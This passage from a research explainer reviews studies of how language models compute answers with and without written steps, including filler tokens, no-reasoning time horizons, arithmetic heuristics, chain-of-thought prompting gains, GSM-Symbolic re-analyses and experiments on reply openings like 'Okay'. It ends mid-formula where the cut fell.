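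Because a network doesn't necessarily use every value that researchers can read from it, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed in one fact and copied the internal state at the filler positions from one question to the other. With 100 dots, the model switched to the other question's answer in 13% of cases. Even when it didn't switch, that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of tokens by probability. In the two-fact task, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler positions.

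On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order with filler as without it, but over more positions. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler seems to give the model's ordinary single pass more positions to use, without turning it into a hidden chain of thought. The researchers chose tasks with clear, nameable intermediate values, so other kinds of hidden computation may be harder to read.

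### Three minutes without steps

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to the model's success rate p on tasks that take people time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

The horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which is where log t = a/b.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated time horizons for models that must answer immediately. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on questions from 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and used prompts and format restrictions to prevent reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days).

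They also measured each question's difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed to solve it. GPT-5.5 could answer at once questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens.

The three-minute figure is approximate. The researchers had measured human times for only some of the benchmarks, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for many of the others. Using only the measured times hardly changed the doubling time, but widened its interval to between about six months and five years. Some questions also test factual recall, and a model that has memorised a fact can give it instantly, however long a person would need.

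METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates horizons for models that can reason and act. Its November 2026 paper, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reports rapid gains in abilities relevant to AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. Because the tasks also differ, a difference between METR's horizons and GPT-5.5's three minutes can't be attributed to written steps alone. METR's tasks are largely software projects, on which a model can run code, see what went wrong and try again. Most questions in Ward and colleagues' main analysis need only a short answer, and only one of its benchmarks has questions that take people more than half an hour.

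The human times behind METR's figures are uncertain too. METR rates a task by how long human testers took to finish it (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

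Growth rates are therefore somewhat safer to compare than the horizons themselves. Ward and colleagues cite an earlier doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with reasoning, about half their own. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because, according to Ward and colleagues, developers have since made most of their gains through written reasoning.

Opus 4.5 solved 45% of Greenblatt's 907 competition problems when answering immediately, and 90.6% of the same problems with up to 12,000 reasoning tokens. It had the knowledge it needed for at least half of the problems it couldn't answer immediately.

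### Inside the network

Arithmetic is useful for studying shortcuts, because a model that gets a sum right could have memorised it, followed a general method or done something in between. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

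Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Suppose another favours results ending in 8. Together they favour 158, 168 and 178, and a few more such rules would single out 158, the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons in this way and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". This mechanism was already the main source of correct answers early in training.

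Lindsey and colleagues found a similar split when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and combining them gives 95. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics research, describes a different explanation from MIT, in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotating it. The two accounts may be compatible, because a position on a helix can encode both a number's size and its last digit, the kinds of property the neurons respond to. Nikankin and colleagues regard such codes as part of a more complex mechanism.

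"Heuristic" is a slightly misleading word here. Each rule is crude, but the rules depend on the actual numbers and together compute an answer that the model need not have seen before. This differs from answering "copper" because Tesla worked with coils. But unlike the carrying method taught in schools, the rules are not guaranteed to cover every case.

Two-hop questions are easier to classify. For the question about Dallas and the capital of Texas, Lindsey and colleagues tested each part separately. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the Texas features were largely unaffected but the model no longer named a capital. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce these separate effects, though the model also has such a link.

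Models answer other questions with no sign of a middle step. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, they could see the English opposite first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the answer was correct. About 82% of all examples clearly belonged to one type or the other. Answers with no visible middle step were more common where the same fixed shift in the model's internal space led from each input to its answer, and they were hardly less accurate. Some of these answers may still have involved a middle step that the logit lens missed.

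Memorisation is the most likely explanation when a model does equally well on easy and hard questions. Greenblatt excluded several well-known collections of competition problems because Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of them correctly, regardless of difficulty. The evidence that a model takes real intermediate steps is strongest where researchers have ruled out a direct link, as with Scala, or changed the middle step and seen the answer change, as with Texas. Most questions people ask a model fall into neither group, so we can't tell from a correct immediate answer how the model found it.

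## How much does asking for steps achieve?

In 2022, a prompt containing worked examples more than tripled a base model's score on school mathematics problems without changing its weights. Later studies found much smaller gains on most other kinds of question. They also showed that a model asked to write steps can still rely on shallow heuristics.

### Eight examples or one sentence

A few-shot prompt normally pairs each example question with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working between the two. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution calculates that the cans hold six balls, then adds the original five to get eleven. The prompt ends with a new problem, about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples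 gave only answers, but when they included working, it generated 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Eight prompt examples with worked steps raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on the GSM8K word problems. The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a trained verifier. This shows that a large model could reach the same level without any training on the task, but not that prompting is better than training, since PaLM was about three times as large as GPT-3.

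The examples helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and did worse than when they answered immediately. On problems that take a single step, the examples helped little or not at all.

Wei and colleagues also read 100 chains of thought from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Of 50 that ended in the right answer, 48 were sound, so at least on these problems the model seldom reached a right answer through bad written reasoning. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 were nearly right, with a calculation slip or a missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

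Worked examples might teach a model a method it didn't have, which would make the gain weaker evidence of unused ability. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using no examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. A second prompt repeated the question and the model's reasoning, and ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". The table shows results for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

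| Task | Immediate answer | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| AddSub (simple word problems) | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The same model scored 15.6% on GSM8K when given eight examples without working, and 48.7% when given eight with working. The single sentence asking for steps therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain from worked examples. It also raised PaLM 540B's score from 12.5% to 43.0%.

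Not every gain in these experiments came from reasoning. A poor baseline prompt can make written steps look much more useful than they are. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, asking for steps raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far below what guessing would achieve. When Kojima and colleagues changed the wording that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without any steps, and the gain disappeared.

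### Where the gain lies

Researchers soon applied the technique to a wide range of tasks. For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences to find where it had helped. In 110 of those papers, they found 1,218 experiments that compared prompts for steps with prompts for an immediate answer. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

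Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. They call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system, as "12 × 4" does but a question about where on a river someone could fill an upright cup on a sunny day does not. Asking for steps raised scores on mathematics problems by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but the gain was close to zero on most tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

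On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from asking for steps came from cases in which the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. This strongly suggests that the steps help mostly with calculation. But the equals sign doesn't separate questions strictly by subject, because it sometimes appears only in the reply and so depends on how the model approached the question.

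Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which part of a calculation benefits from written steps. If someone counted 48 people and overstated the true number by 20%, planning means writing 48 ÷ 1.2, and execution means getting 40. They had models write each plan as a short program, then compared three ways of finishing: the model stated the result immediately, the model worked through the program in writing, or a computer ran it. Working through the program in writing helped a lot, and running it on a computer usually helped more. Having a plan did not account for most of the gain. These findings fit the theoretical results on serial computation.

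This account does not easily explain results on questions that require combining facts. Sprague and colleagues found that written steps gave no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of such questions. But written steps greatly helped GPT-4o on Yang and colleagues' multi-hop questions, which exclude shortcuts that most benchmarks allow. Written steps may add little on an ordinary knowledge test partly because the model can already reach the right answer by a shortcut.

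Comparisons of this kind also tend to overstate the benefit of written steps, because a chain of thought uses more computation than an immediate answer. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by combining immediate answers to several prompts. They therefore don't count the 0.7-point difference on other tasks as a success for chain of thought.

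### When the request is redundant

By 2024, chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 were already writing steps for reasoning problems by default, so asking for them made less difference. *Prompting Science Report 2*, published by Wharton School researchers in June 2025, measured the effect of asking on graduate-level science questions. For models without special training in reasoning, asking for steps generally raised average accuracy a little. It also made the answers more variable, so models sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took roughly 20% to 80% longer to answer.

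The steps themselves can still help. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about twice as many of Greenblatt's competition problems with reasoning as without. The Wharton researchers measured the effect of asking for steps, which changes little because training has taught the models they tested to write steps most of the time anyway.

Base models are different because nobody has trained them to answer this way. The two-token opening that Wang and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B added 36 points on MATH-500. That is a larger gain than Kojima and colleagues got with PaLM on GSM8K, even though Olmo has about one seventy-fifth as many parameters.

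### The wrong apples

A chain of thought consists of choices about what to work out next, and a model can make those choices heuristically. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, tested this with problems like the following:

- Peggy has 5 apples.
- Walter has 2 more apples than Peggy.
- Judy's mother has 3 fewer apples than Peggy.
- Judy has 2 more apples than Walter.

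The shortest solution to "How many apples does Judy have?" goes from Peggy (5) to Walter (7) to Judy (9). The sentence about Judy's mother is irrelevant, but it contains Judy's name, so a model that chooses sentences by the words they share with the question may choose it.

The researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each GSM8K problem and prompted four models, with four solved examples, to write only the necessary steps. GPT-4 used the sentence in its reasoning in 21.1% of problems when the sentence was an ordinary distraction, and in 35.5% when it shared a name with the question. For Google's PaLM 2, the rate rose from 18.4% to 57.9%. Putting the irrelevant sentence first had much less effect on these problems, but it raised GPT-3.5's rate from 21% to 49% on artificial ones.

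A second experiment tested when this happens. The researchers gave models artificial five-step problems with the correct chain supplied up to some point, and let them choose the next step. Both a relevant sentence and a distractor mentioned the person from the latest step. Models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained before the answer, typically more than half the time at the early steps. The trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

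The likely reason is that models can look only a limited number of steps ahead. To know that Walter matters and Judy's mother doesn't, a model has to trace the problem back from Judy inside the network, before it writes anything about either of them. Choosing the first step is therefore like immediately answering a smaller question. The model has less to trace as the chain gets closer to the end.

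However, an irrelevant step isn't necessarily an error. A chain can include a calculation of how many apples Judy's mother has and still reach the correct answer of 9, and a person who doesn't yet see the solution might also make that calculation. The experiment measures how efficiently models choose their steps, so it shows that a written chain can contain heuristic choices but not how often those choices cause wrong answers. It covers only older models and two arithmetic tasks, and GPT-4 almost never used the irrelevant sentence on the simpler artificial problems.

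### Taller stacks

If worked examples teach a procedure, a model should be able to apply it to larger problems. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this in Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise in which a program rearranges blocks one at a time. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The examples in the prompts used stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems used up to 20 blocks.

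The researchers wrote prompts that ranged from very general to very specific. One contained worked examples that explained why each action was possible, a format suited to any planning problem. Another demonstrated a method for any Blocksworld problem, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. A third demonstrated only how to build one stack from blocks already on the table. The results table gives accuracy on 261 of these single-stack problems.

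| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Format for any planning problem | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Method for all of Blocksworld | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Method for a single stack | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

"Let's think step by step" barely changed accuracy here, and none of the prompts kept accuracy high as the stacks grew. Stechly and colleagues conclude that models match the pattern of the examples instead of learning the procedure. They also argue that only the most specific prompt gives a large improvement, but their results don't fit this claim well. With GPT-4, the method for all of Blocksworld did nearly as well as the single-stack method, and with Claude 3 Opus it did considerably better.

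Lower accuracy on taller stacks is also ambiguous. Each block above the bottom one takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down, so a stack of 3 takes 4 actions and a stack of 20 takes 38. A model that followed the right method but got each action right 95% of the time would build 81% of the 3-block stacks and 14% of the 20-block stacks.

Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out accumulating errors as the explanation with another task, simplifying nested expressions of single-digit numbers such as 3/(9−(5+1)). Five models correctly answered all 118 of the individual calculations that could come up, yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy still fell as the expressions grew longer. The researchers infer that accumulating errors can't be the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can also make mistakes when it finds the innermost bracket or copies the rest of the expression, and the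 118 calculations didn't test either skill.

GPT-4 Turbo did much better on a coin-flipping task. The model is told who flipped a coin and who didn't, and must answer whether it is still heads up, which is the parity problem in everyday language. Given examples from Wei and colleagues, it made no mistakes with up to four people and stayed above 90% accuracy until there were 31. This procedure is easy to extend because the model only has to count flips, but the model did extend it far beyond the examples. When the task was to join the last letters of a list of words, the model usually failed on longer lists. Its answers contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number.

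Other problems are difficult because they may take several attempts. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A player who starts with 4 + 9 = 13 can no longer reach 24 and has to go back. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that models shown worked examples of this game imitated their style but often failed to find a solution. Worked examples usually go straight to the answer, without the failed attempts that a new problem may involve.

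Training on longer chains has helped with some planning problems. Later in 2024, researchers from the same group as Stechly tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved nearly all the small Blocksworld problems, but its accuracy fell sharply on large ones.

### New names and numbers

Models may also have seen a benchmark's questions during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, all requiring the same reasoning as the original, and tested 25 models on them with eight worked examples in each prompt.

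They also made harder versions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. A harder version adds a lower rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. Another set adds a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

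| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They point out that scores fall when the numbers in the questions change, and that scores vary between sets of questions that differ only in names and numbers.

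The variation is the weakest part of this evidence. A model that solves each question with probability p will, on a set of 100 independent questions, have a standard deviation of

√(100 × p × (1 − p))

For p = 75%, this is 4.3 points, so most scores would fall between 66% and 84% by chance. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model averaged about 75%, with scores from roughly 69% to 81%. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes this argument in more detail and adds that people also occasionally slip when a problem's numbers change.

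The same article offers another reason for the lower scores. In one original question, the total number of toys is 62, but the template draws it from between 100 and 500. Larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three sums right was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original, a difference of 4.5 points. The model's score fell by 5.9 points across the whole benchmark. One template can't explain the results for all 100, but it shows that harder arithmetic could account for much of a drop this size.

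A later re-analysis supports this criticism. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change between the original questions and the new versions. The numbers in the new versions were indeed larger overall, and after the researchers adjusted for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Five of the eight models also showed no significant change under any of the four other prompt formats tested, two of which asked for a short program instead of a worked answer.

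With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points is hard to detect, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is unaffected. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, though they don't share those assumptions. The evidence that new names and numbers generally lower scores is therefore weak, although they probably do for some small models. The much larger drop from adding two conditions has a simpler explanation, which is that those questions require more work.

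### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses caused far larger drops, which chance and arithmetic can't explain. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

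Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant clause, so a model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. Most of the stronger models did no better, although some weaker ones improved considerably. The models seem to follow a heuristic of turning every number into an operation, even when they are asked for steps and shown the right ones.

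But a model might also have a good reason to use the extra number. People who write word problems seldom include irrelevant details, so a reader could assume the small kiwis aren't supposed to count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant.

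With all the new clauses included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant, such as one saying that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. It classified a clause about last month's sale price as ambiguous, because a reader might think that price still applied. On the questions containing those 117 clauses, accuracy fell by at most two points, and no drop was statistically significant.

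GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the model was in the original study and isn't a reasoning model. The retest used the August 2024 version. If it can ignore plainly irrelevant clauses, ambiguity probably caused much of GPT-4o's original 32-point drop, and no new training was needed to fix the drop.

The filtering leaves room for doubt, however. GPT-5.5 may have rejected the very clauses that language models tend to misread, which would make the remaining questions easy for them. Claude Opus 4.6, the other model that judged the clauses, kept 36% of them and often disagreed with GPT-5.5, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero with its selection too. With a sample of only 117, the margin of error for a model with 95% accuracy is about four points, which is small enough to rule out a collapse but not a slight weakness. People would need to judge the original clauses to settle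 how many are ambiguous. The kiwi question itself seems clear, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

### What a prompt can and can't reach

The results for PaLM 540B are strong evidence against the claim that models fail reasoning problems because they lack the ability to solve them, at least in school mathematics. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by about 30 points without changing its weights or giving it any information about the solution, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it failed by default. Worked examples raised accuracy further, but some of that gain may have come from the methods they demonstrated.

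The smaller models of 2022 are more likely to have lacked the ability, since the prompts that helped PaLM didn't help them. Size alone can't explain this, because Olmo-3-7B is also small, but its training text included reasoning examples that earlier small models didn't have. Training may therefore have given Olmo an ability that those models lacked, though through next-token prediction, without rewarding the model for its steps.

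For tall Blocksworld stacks, neither claim has much support. A handful of prompts failed, but a better prompt might succeed. A model that knows the method could still fail through small errors. Sampling many answers to each problem would help distinguish these cases.

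## Why does a prompt for steps work at all?

Experiments have traced much of the effect of prompts like "Let's think step by step" to the training text, in particular which facts appear together and which words usually come before worked reasoning.

### Facts that rarely appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that steps help because each document covers only a few closely related things. For example, Wikipedia's page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe Paris's climate. A model that writes "Paris" first can use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has hardly seen.

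The simplest case has three variables, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1. A influences B, and B influences C. Suppose the training text shows A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. Because A affects C only through B,

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 80% of the time. If A is 1, then C is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A model that was not trained on examples containing both A and C may, if prompted for C immediately, give C's overall frequency, which is 50% if A is equally often 0 and 1. If the model generates a value for B first, it only needs the relationships it has learned between A and B and between B and C. Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce the error on chains like this under an idealised training objective.

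Their experiment used ten random networks of 100 variables each. For each network, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples, each listing the values of variables from one neighbourhood of the network. They kept 25 strongly related pairs of variables from appearing in the same sample. After training, they gave the transformer one variable of a pair and had it estimate the other, either directly or after generating other variables that it selected.

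The intermediate variables made the estimates much more accurate. The transformers did almost as well when they chose these variables themselves as when they used the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables didn't help. Steps also made little difference when each training sample included nearly all the variables. In another control, the samples followed the neighbourhoods of a different network, so the variables in a sample often had little influence on each other. Transformers trained on these samples had no reliable links to chain together, and their estimates stayed close to how often each value occurred overall. Giving the usual value regardless of the question is a shallow heuristic, and here it came from training text that didn't contain the right links.

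Direct estimates were almost perfect for pairs that had appeared together in neighbourhood samples. This fits Yang and colleagues' suspicion that models answer two-hop questions more easily when a country links the two facts, because text often presents facts about a country together. This account explains why steps help a model connect facts, but not why they help with a long calculation, where the limit on serial computation matters more.

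### Steps without a prompt

If pretraining teaches models to write steps, some of their answers should contain steps even when nobody asks for them. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for such answers in base models, including Google's PaLM-2 Large. Models often generate text by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Wang and Zhou instead generated ten answers to each question, starting one with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continuing each greedily.

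One question asks for the total price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The greedy answer was "$60.00". The answer that began with the tenth most probable token started "We can calculate" and reached the correct total, $64. Asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model greedily answered "odd", but an answer that began with a less probable token first gave the year, 1964, and then correctly said that it was even.

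To select an answer without knowing which is correct, Wang and Zhou measured the model's confidence in the answer's tokens. For each token, they took the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely choices, then averaged the gaps. The average was 0.994 for the $64 answer and 0.029 for the greedy one. Among the ten answers to each of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the one with the highest confidence contained steps 88% of the time.

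Selecting by confidence raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%. A version that Google had trained to follow instructions scored 67.8% with greedy decoding. Prompting the base model for steps scored higher than both, at 75.1%. The prompt seems to move chains that the model would otherwise rank low to the top of its ranking.

The method found fewer good chains when a task took three or more steps. On the coin-flipping task, accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 48% to 55% with four, where guessing gives 50%. The model often lost track of the coin. In longer arithmetic problems, its written steps tended to go from left to right and ignore the order of operations. Wang and Zhou say that on such tasks, worked examples in a prompt both teach the model a procedure and bring out what it can already do. They suggest that good chains are rarer for tasks that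 are rare in pretraining text, but they didn't test this by changing that text.

### A full stop, a blank line and "Okay"

Wang and colleagues did change the text. They began with openings like the one that raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. Their technique, prefilling, fixes the first tokens of the reply and lets the model write the rest. With x for the problem, c for the opening and y for the rest of the reply,

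p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Prefilling fixes c, so the result depends only on the second factor, how the model continues after that opening.

To choose an opening without using correct answers, the researchers took 20 short openings that the model was already likely to produce and sampled 16 replies with each opening on each of 30 training problems. They measured how much the final answers disagreed using entropy, which is 0 bits if all 16 answers are the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. The chosen opening, a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay", had an average entropy of 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 with no fixed opening. Answers can agree and still be wrong, since a model may repeat the same mistake, but when the researchers tested 500 openings against the correct answers, the chosen one was within 1.1 points of the best.

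The prompt already told the model to solve the problem "step by step", so 42% is its accuracy when asked for steps. The request often failed because of how the reply began. Without a fixed opening, more than half the replies started with a single line break, often followed by "Answer" and an answer with no steps. Only 25% of the replies that started with a single line break were correct, compared with 72% of those that started with a blank line. Of the replies that started with a blank line, 95% continued with "Okay".

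The opening also made replies longer, from an average of about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, so the model might have done better simply because it wrote more. Two controls count against this explanation:

- Some other openings produced replies about twice as long as those with "Okay", yet scored below the model with no fixed opening.
- When the researchers cut all replies off at the same length, "Okay" still gave higher accuracy at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

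The effect also depended on where the word was inserted. In a separate test, the model scored 38% with no inserted word. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy to between 69% and 71%, but inserting it at the start of any of the next four lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. The researchers compared the network's activations with those it produced on training documents. Wherever "Okay" appeared, the activations at first became more like those for reasoning text, but the change lasted only when the word came early. By the third paragraph, the text already written apparently influences what follows more than one new word does.

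Some models don't show this effect. With the same prompt, none of the openings tested raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy above 2%, largely because the grading program could rarely find an answer in its replies. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 19%, and adding the openings lowered that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had additional training on mathematical text, already wrote out solutions and scored 63%. The opening "Okay" lowered its accuracy by about three points.

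### Teaching a model to reason after "Chicken"

Olmo-3-7B's developers released its training data, so researchers can search it for the source of the effect. The data for mid-training, a late stage of text prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix, includes reasoning traces from other models. 83% of these traces begin with "Okay".

To test whether this pattern gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mix of 10 billion tokens. They then repeated mid-training from the same starting weights, once with the original text and once with the edited text. A third version used the edited text but also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a large set of short questions and answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when the reply began with a full stop, a blank line and the given word.

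| Fixed opening word | Original text | "Okay" replaced by "Chicken" | "Question:" also replaced by "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed opening | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

One problem was to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10. Starting from "Chicken", the model trained on the original text invented a puzzle about boxes of chicken nuggets and answered 18. The model trained on the edited text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. In ordinary sentences, it still used "chicken" for the bird or the food. In the third version, "Okay" made the model write a new question about a different equation and answer that instead.

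Accuracy was low overall partly because the models received only a tenth of the usual mid-training. When the researchers repeated the first edit on the full 100 billion tokens, accuracy with "Chicken" was 77%, compared with 18% for a model trained on the unedited text. They found the same pattern in SmolLM3-3B, another open model.

Other results show that the first word of the traces isn't the whole explanation. "Okay" kept its effect after the researchers removed it from the mid-training text, probably because it already helped before mid-training. "Hmm" worked almost as well as "Okay" in the model trained on the original text, although only 13 of nearly 149,000 traces start with it. The model may have learned its use from elsewhere in the text. Accuracy with no fixed opening also rose after the edits, and the researchers didn't establish why.

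They then tried the same thing with an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the mid-training text. This raised accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" from 6% to 17%. Accuracy with "Think step by step" also rose, from 12% to 15%, even though the phrase was no longer in the mid-training text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general effect of the edit, but the nonsense instruction gained 11 points, compared with 3 for the real one.

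A phrase that describes no method can therefore work as well as one that does. The meaning of "step by step" may still help, particularly in larger models with more varied training, but the experiment shows that a model can respond to such a request without relying on what the words mean.

### Letters that shift and rotate

If models learn from text to write steps, their steps may work only on problems like those in the text. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained transformers from scratch on an artificial task so that they would know everything in the training data.

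The task applies two operations in turn to a short string of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. For example, APPL becomes NCCY after the first operation and CCYN after the second. The model writes the middle string as its chain of thought and the last one as its answer. It got everything right on combinations it had trained on. Zhao and colleagues then changed the task, the length and the format.

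The two operations, shifting and rotating a string, can form four ordered pairs. Models trained on three of the pairs got the fourth right only 0.01% of the time. When the missing pair was two shifts in a row, the model wrote the middle string correctly but then finished as it would have for a similar pair from training. When models trained only on shifting and then rotating were asked to rotate first, their final answers were all correct, because the order doesn't affect the result. But their middle strings were all wrong, because they had written the steps for shifting first.

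Models trained on strings of four letters got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right. They often added or dropped letters to bring the length back to four. Models trained on two operations also failed when given one or three.

In the format test, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced more tokens in the question. This is the least convincing of the three tests, because deleting a letter from APPL changes the problem itself.

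Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. With B for the largest possible error on a question, and Δ for the distance between the training questions and the test questions, on a scale from 0 to 1,

test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data

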